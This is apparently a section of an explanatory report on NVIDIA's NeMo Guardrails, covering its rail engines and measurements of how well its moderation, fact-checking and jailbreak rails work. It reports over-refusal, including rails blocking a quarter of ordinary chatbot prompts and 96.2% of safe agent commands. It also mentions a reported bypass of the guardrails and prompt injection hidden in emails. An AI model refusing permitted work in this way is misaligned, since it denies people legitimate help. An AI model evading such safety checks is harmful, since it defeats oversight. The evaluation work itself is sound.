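All these checks depend on how well a general LLM follows the prompt. If a developer's LLM does so unreliably, NVIDIA now recommends using a model built for the task. For moderation, it suggests its own Nemotron Content Safety model, Llama Guard 3 or ShieldGemma. For fact-checking, developers can use AlignScore, which relies on a much older and smaller kind of language model to score how consistent a reply is with the evidence. Release 0.6.0 added support for it two months after the NeMo Guardrails paper. Patronus AI's Lynx, a larger model, detects hallucinations in answers based on documents.

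These models run at the same points in a conversation as the self-checks. To use one, a developer replaces `self check input` with `content safety check input` in `config.yml` and names the model. The library now contains 36 built-in rails, many of which send text to services from security companies such as Cisco, CrowdStrike and Zscaler.

Some topical rules have moved from dialog rails to input rails. NVIDIA's topic control model is an input rail that judges the user's message directly, so it avoids the politics rule's weakness of needing a matching canonical form. But an input rail can only reject or alter a message, so a developer still needs dialog rails to give one prepared reply to politics questions and another to refund questions.

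### Two engines

Until 2026, every rail ran through the Colang runtime, even a simple check on a user's message. Release 0.21.0, which Gitpedia dates to 12 March 2026, added a second engine called IORails alongside the older one, LLMRails. IORails reads a description of the rail, called a manifest, and calls the rail's action directly instead of running a Colang flow. At first it supported only four flows, for content safety on input and output, topic control and jailbreak detection. Since release 0.24.0 it has run all but a few of the built-in rail actions that do not need data from the Colang runtime.

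NVIDIA's *Rail Engine Support* counts the flows that each engine can run. One rail may provide several flows, such as one for input and one for output.

| Position | Built-in flows | LLMRails | IORails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 34 | 34 | 33 |
| Output | 36 | 36 | 29 |
| Retrieval | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Tool call | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Tool result | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 87 | 81 | 68 |

The table leaves out dialog rails, which developers write themselves. These still need the Colang runtime, so only LLMRails can run them. IORails has no document search, so it cannot run retrieval rails either. Of the safety checks from 2023, it runs input and output moderation but not the LLM-based fact-checking or hallucination rails, because it does not keep the retrieved passages needed for fact-checking or the bot's last prompt, which is needed for hallucination detection.

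IORails, an engine built for speed, has an option called speculative generation that starts the LLM's reply while the input rails are still checking the message, and discards the reply if a rail blocks the message. The user never sees the discarded reply, but the LLM has already received the message. IORails turns the option off if an input rail masks data, because the LLM would otherwise receive the names and addresses that the rail was about to remove.

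Developers do not have to choose an engine. The Python class `Guardrails` uses IORails if IORails can run the whole configuration, and LLMRails otherwise. NVIDIA's server uses LLMRails unless the developer changes a setting. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, input and output rails are the most common, so many applications could probably use IORails, the faster engine.

Dana's assistant could not use the ready-made checks on tool calls, because they run only on IORails and its dialog and retrieval rails need LLMRails. If its developer added the check for approved tools and argument formats, `Guardrails` would fall back to LLMRails and skip that check, with only a warning in the log. If the developer added one of the newer per-tool checks, `Guardrails` would not start. To protect the leave records, the developer would have to write a check in Python, as in 2023.

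## How well did the rails work, and what did they cost?

Most of the evidence on the 2023 toolkit comes from NVIDIA. For their October 2023 paper, Rebedea and colleagues tested how often the LLM's paraphrase matched the developer's, how many harmful requests the moderation rails blocked, and how well two other rails caught false answers. They mainly used two OpenAI models of the time, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo, so the scores are now out of date.

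### How often the paraphrase matched

The shoe shop's politics rule requires a paraphrase to match the rule's canonical form. To measure how often such matches occur, the researchers used a public collection of banking questions sorted into 77 intents. They gave each intent a canonical form and a simple flow, then ran 231 test messages, three per intent. They also varied how many examples of each intent the runtime could search.

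| Model | Examples per intent | Exact match | Match if similar wording counts | Correct next step (exact matching) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | All | 77% | 82% | 83% |
| text-davinci-003 | 3 | 65% | not reported | 73% |
| text-davinci-003 | 1 | 50% | not reported | 63% |
| llama2-13b-chat | All | 76% | not reported | 78% |
| falcon-7b-instruct | All | 70% | 76% | 75% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | All | 38% | 73% | 45% |
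| dolly-v2-3b | All | 32% | 62% | 40% |

Even with every example available, text-davinci-003 missed the exact canonical form for about 53 of the 231 messages, and a rule that needed the match would not have run for any of them. The LLM then generated the next step itself and sometimes produced the one the developer had written, which is why the last column is higher. The bot still did something else for about one message in six. With one example per intent, the match failed half the time. Rebedea and colleagues advise developers to write at least three examples, one more than the shoe shop's politics rule has, but even with three the model missed about a third of the messages.

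A shop with a few very different topics should do better than a bank with 77 similar ones. On a second collection, 226 small-talk messages with broader intents, text-davinci-003 matched 89% to the correct intent. The test messages were ordinary, though, and a customer trying to get round a rule will phrase things in ways that are harder to match.

Accepting similar wording nearly doubled gpt-3.5-turbo's score, so more than half of its failures were only differences in phrasing. The change helped less on small talk, where the score rose from 44% to 56%. A company that moved its rules unchanged from text-davinci-003 to gpt-3.5-turbo would have lost about half of its exact matches on the banking questions. Cohen had promised that the toolkit worked with all LLMs, without mentioning that results could differ this much between them.

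Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models*, argue that the toolkit's effectiveness is "closely tied" to nearest-neighbour search, the vector search for similar examples. The scores for one and three examples support this, since the search can only find what the developer has written. But the LLM still has to write the canonical form using those examples. With all the examples available, the five models scored from 32% to 77%, so the choice of model seems to matter at least as much as the search.

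### Blocking harmful requests

To test the moderation rails, Rebedea and colleagues drew 200 prompts from two datasets from the AI company Anthropic. Half were prompts that human raters had scored as most successful at drawing inappropriate answers from a model, and the other half were genuine requests for help. They also counted a prompt as blocked if the model refused it by itself.

Without rails, text-davinci-003 blocked 24% of the harmful prompts. The input check raised this to 87%, and using both the input and output checks raised it to 97%, but the two checks also blocked 5% of the helpful prompts. Without rails, gpt-3.5-turbo blocked 93% of the harmful prompts. With both checks, it blocked about 99% of them and 2% of the helpful prompts.

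The gain for text-davinci-003 was 73 prompts out of 100, far too many to be due to chance. For gpt-3.5-turbo it was about six, and another sample of 100 could easily have given three or ten. The rails also blocked two helpful requests that gpt-3.5-turbo alone would have answered.

Half the prompts in this test were harmful, whereas most requests from a company's customers are harmless. Suppose a company receives 10,000 messages and 100 of them are harmful. At the rates for gpt-3.5-turbo, the rails would stop six more harmful messages and turn away 198 people with ordinary requests. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the six messages would have caused.

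The smallest share of harmful prompts got through when the rails worked with a model that already refused most of them. This fits the researchers' advice not to rely on the toolkit alone for safety. They also describe the sample applications as demonstrations, which developers should strengthen and test before releasing them to customers.

Robust Intelligence, which sold a rival product, reported that it could bypass the guardrails, and NVIDIA said it had fixed one of the causes, according to the Financial Times' *Nvidia’s AI software tricked into leaking data* (2023). In response, Cohen called the software a "starting point" for building chatbots and said the report had identified further steps a company would need to take before putting one into production. He said NVIDIA had received no other reports of misbehaviour, but would not say how many businesses were using the software.

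### Catching false answers

Rebedea and colleagues tested the fact-checking rail on MS MARCO, a public collection of questions with passages and answers. They had text-davinci-003 rewrite correct answers into similar ones that the passages did not support, then mixed equal numbers of correct and unsupported answers. Both OpenAI models judged about 80% of the answers correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers do not report how many answers the models judged.

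If a bot usually gives supported answers, most of the answers flagged by a rail with 80% accuracy would be supported. For example, if 950 of 1,000 answers have support in the documents and the rail is equally accurate on both kinds, it would catch 40 of the 50 unsupported answers but also flag 190 supported ones. In practice, gpt-3.5-turbo was better at spotting unsupported answers, and text-davinci-003 was better at recognising supported ones.

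The hallucination test had only 20 questions, all with a false premise, such as when the undersea city in the Gulf of Mexico was established. A good reply would point out that the question has no answer, which text-davinci-003 never did. The rail caught 14 of its 20 failures (70%). The paper's two figures for gpt-3.5-turbo differ. In the main text, the rail raises the share of questions handled properly from 65% to 95%, a gain of six questions. The appendix lists the gain as 25%, which would be five questions if this means percentage points.

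A difference of one question hardly matters. A larger problem is that the test had no questions with real answers, so it doesn't measure how often the rail would cast doubt on a true statement.

The paper reports no test of security rails, although NVIDIA had advertised them alongside topical and safety rails. A fixed list of approved services does need less of this kind of testing than an LLM's judgement. Dong and colleagues complain more broadly that NeMo Guardrails, Llama Guard and Guardrails AI provide "only the basic infrastructure", without thorough studies of whether developers can build a satisfactory guardrail from it. The complaint was fair given the size of NVIDIA's tests, although NVIDIA did include tools that let developers repeat those tests on their own rails.

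### Three calls for one reply

A message that no rule or prepared wording covers takes three LLM calls, which must run in sequence because each needs the previous one's result. Rebedea and colleagues put the time and cost at about three times those of a single call, plus slightly more because the prompts are longer. Each moderation check by an LLM adds another call. A prepared refusal takes only one call, so it is much cheaper.

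The researchers were already investigating whether one call could produce all three results. The toolkit now has a setting for this, `single_call`, which by default falls back to separate calls if the single one fails. With another setting, `embeddings_only`, the runtime interprets the message by vector search alone. This removes an LLM call, but it also makes the criticism by Dong and colleagues much stronger, because no LLM can make up for a poor search result.

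Developers can also run several input or output rails in parallel, so the user waits only about as long as the slowest check takes. A cache can store results from a safety model for reuse. All four options are off by default, according to NVIDIA's *Configuration Reference*.

Smaller models probably made more difference. In VentureBeat's *Nvidia boosts agentic AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*, NVIDIA's Kari Briski said that people who first added guardrails used larger LLMs for the checks, and acknowledged that companies worried about the delay. NVIDIA responded by releasing three small models in January 2025.

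NVIDIA tested them on a bot that answered questions about a company, with Llama 3.1 70B as the main model. NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* reports results for 215 interactions, about a tenth of which had more than one turn:

| Rails in use | Average response time | 95% of responses within | Policy violations detected |
|---|---|---|---|
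| None | 0.91 s | 0.97 s | 75.0% |
| Content moderation | 1.29 s | 1.38 s | 83.0% |
| Content moderation and jailbreak detection | 1.36 s | 1.45 s | 89.1% |
| All three | 1.44 s | 1.66 s | 98.9% |

The three rails together added about half a second of latency, or 58%, compared with about 200% for the 2023 design. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the three calls in the 2023 design steered the conversation, while these rails only check messages. Adding dialog rails would increase the delay further. The system also generated text more slowly with the rails, at 98.7 tokens per second instead of 112.9.

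Without rails, the main model and its instructions handled three quarters of the violations. NVIDIA does not separately report how often the rails wrongly refused ordinary requests, which a company would want to know before adding all three rails.

NVIDIA also advertises a test of five rails running in parallel, which it says raised compliance by a factor of 1.5 while adding about half a second of delay. An increase that large would take a 75% compliance rate past 100%, so the test must have started from a lower rate or used a different measure.

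### Measurements from outside NVIDIA

Few independent measurements of the toolkit exist, even in late 2026. Thoughtworks (2025), a software consultancy, moved it to "Adopt", the top rating in its technology guide, citing its teams' use of the toolkit but giving no measurements. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* notes that there is "no common standard" for evaluating the models that do the checking. Artificial Analysis ran its comparison in partnership with NVIDIA and tested such models without the toolkit.

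The broadest comparison, *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025), comes from researchers at Enkrypt AI, which sells competing guardrails. They tested NeMo Guardrails with gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on five sets of attacks and five sets meant to show whether a guardrail leaves harmless requests alone. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a check misses cases or raises false alarms.

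NeMo Guardrails scored between 0.84 and 0.98 on the attacks. It beat Enkrypt's main product on two of the five sets, a result the researchers had no commercial reason to want. But it was much slower, averaging 0.69 seconds against 0.05.

NeMo Guardrails did worse on harmless requests. On prompts from Arena, a collection of ordinary chatbot requests, its F1 score was 0.858, the lowest of the 22 systems and configurations compared. If every Arena prompt was harmless, as seems likely, the only possible error was blocking one, and F1 equals 2r/(1 + r), where r is the share of prompts allowed. That makes r about 0.75, so the rails blocked about a quarter of the prompts. By the same calculation, they blocked only about 3% of the prompts in another set, NoRobots. The average delay across the harmless sets was 1.02 seconds.

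*Quantifying the Safety Tax*, a March 2026 post by the blogger zihaoliu, reports a very different result. The rails blocked none of the 241 harmless prompts that zihaoliu evaluated, even though these were chosen to sound alarming, such as a question about how to "kill a zombie process" in Linux. The prompts for the self-checks explicitly allowed educational questions and words with two meanings, which probably explains much of the difference. NVIDIA advises developers to adapt the prompts, and doing so seems to have helped here.

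The main model in that test was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused 108 of 110 openly harmful requests with only a careful system prompt. The rails stopped the other two. They helped more against malicious instructions hidden in emails and documents, where they cut the share of successful attacks from 28.9% to 10.5%. As in the 2023 moderation results, the rails helped most where the model was weakest.

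The rails increased tokens per request by 65%, from 656 to 1,084. The median delay grew by 443 milliseconds, or 6.8%, which was not statistically significant, though harmless requests took 600 to 960 milliseconds longer. These figures warrant some caution because zihaoliu reports 500 prompts per setup but lists categories that add up to 610. The test also sent requests one at a time, so it did not measure how the rails would perform with many users at once.

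Delay and accuracy also depend on which check the developer chooses. Red Hat's *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (2026) compares how two rails handle jailbreaks and prompt injection (text that tries to override a bot's instructions), using a mix of safe and risky prompts. Red Hat distributes the toolkit, so it isn't neutral, but it did not present the weaker rail favorably.

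One rail looked for fixed text patterns. It took a median of 14 milliseconds but was right only 51% of the time, because it caught just 17% of the attacks. The other used DeBERTa, a small language model trained to classify text. It was right 89% of the time, caught 82% of the attacks and wrongly blocked about 2% of the safe prompts. Its median time was 45 milliseconds on a laptop, although one check in twenty took at least 294 milliseconds. Red Hat suggests using patterns for a few specific cases and the classifier for everything else.

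By far the worst result comes from *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), which presents a competing tool for checking AI agents' actions. Yang took the rail that checks users' messages and adapted it to judge agents' actions, such as shell commands, with DeepSeek-V3 as the model. Over 300 scenarios, the rail missed no dangerous actions but wrongly blocked 96.2% of the safe ones, including routine commands like `git status`. When Yang queried DeepSeek-V3 directly with a different prompt, it wrongly blocked only 7.5%. The rail was also slower, with a median of 3.6 seconds against 1.3. A second set of 630 scenarios produced similar results.

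Yang blames the rail's design, which is meant for chatbots, where an unnecessary refusal does little harm. That may be part of the reason, but the same model could evidently tell most safe actions from dangerous ones. The rail may also have blocked nearly everything because its prompt was unsuitable or because it failed to parse the model's answers, since the self-check treats an empty answer as unsafe. The result is weak evidence of how well the rails work in chatbots, but it is a good reason to test a rail before using it on an agent.

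Rails can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's judgement. According to NVIDIA, release 0.24.0 fixed a fault that made the toolkit count a content-safety check as successful when it could not read the safety model's response. The release also stopped the server from reporting a pass when the rails a developer requested could not run on the messages supplied.
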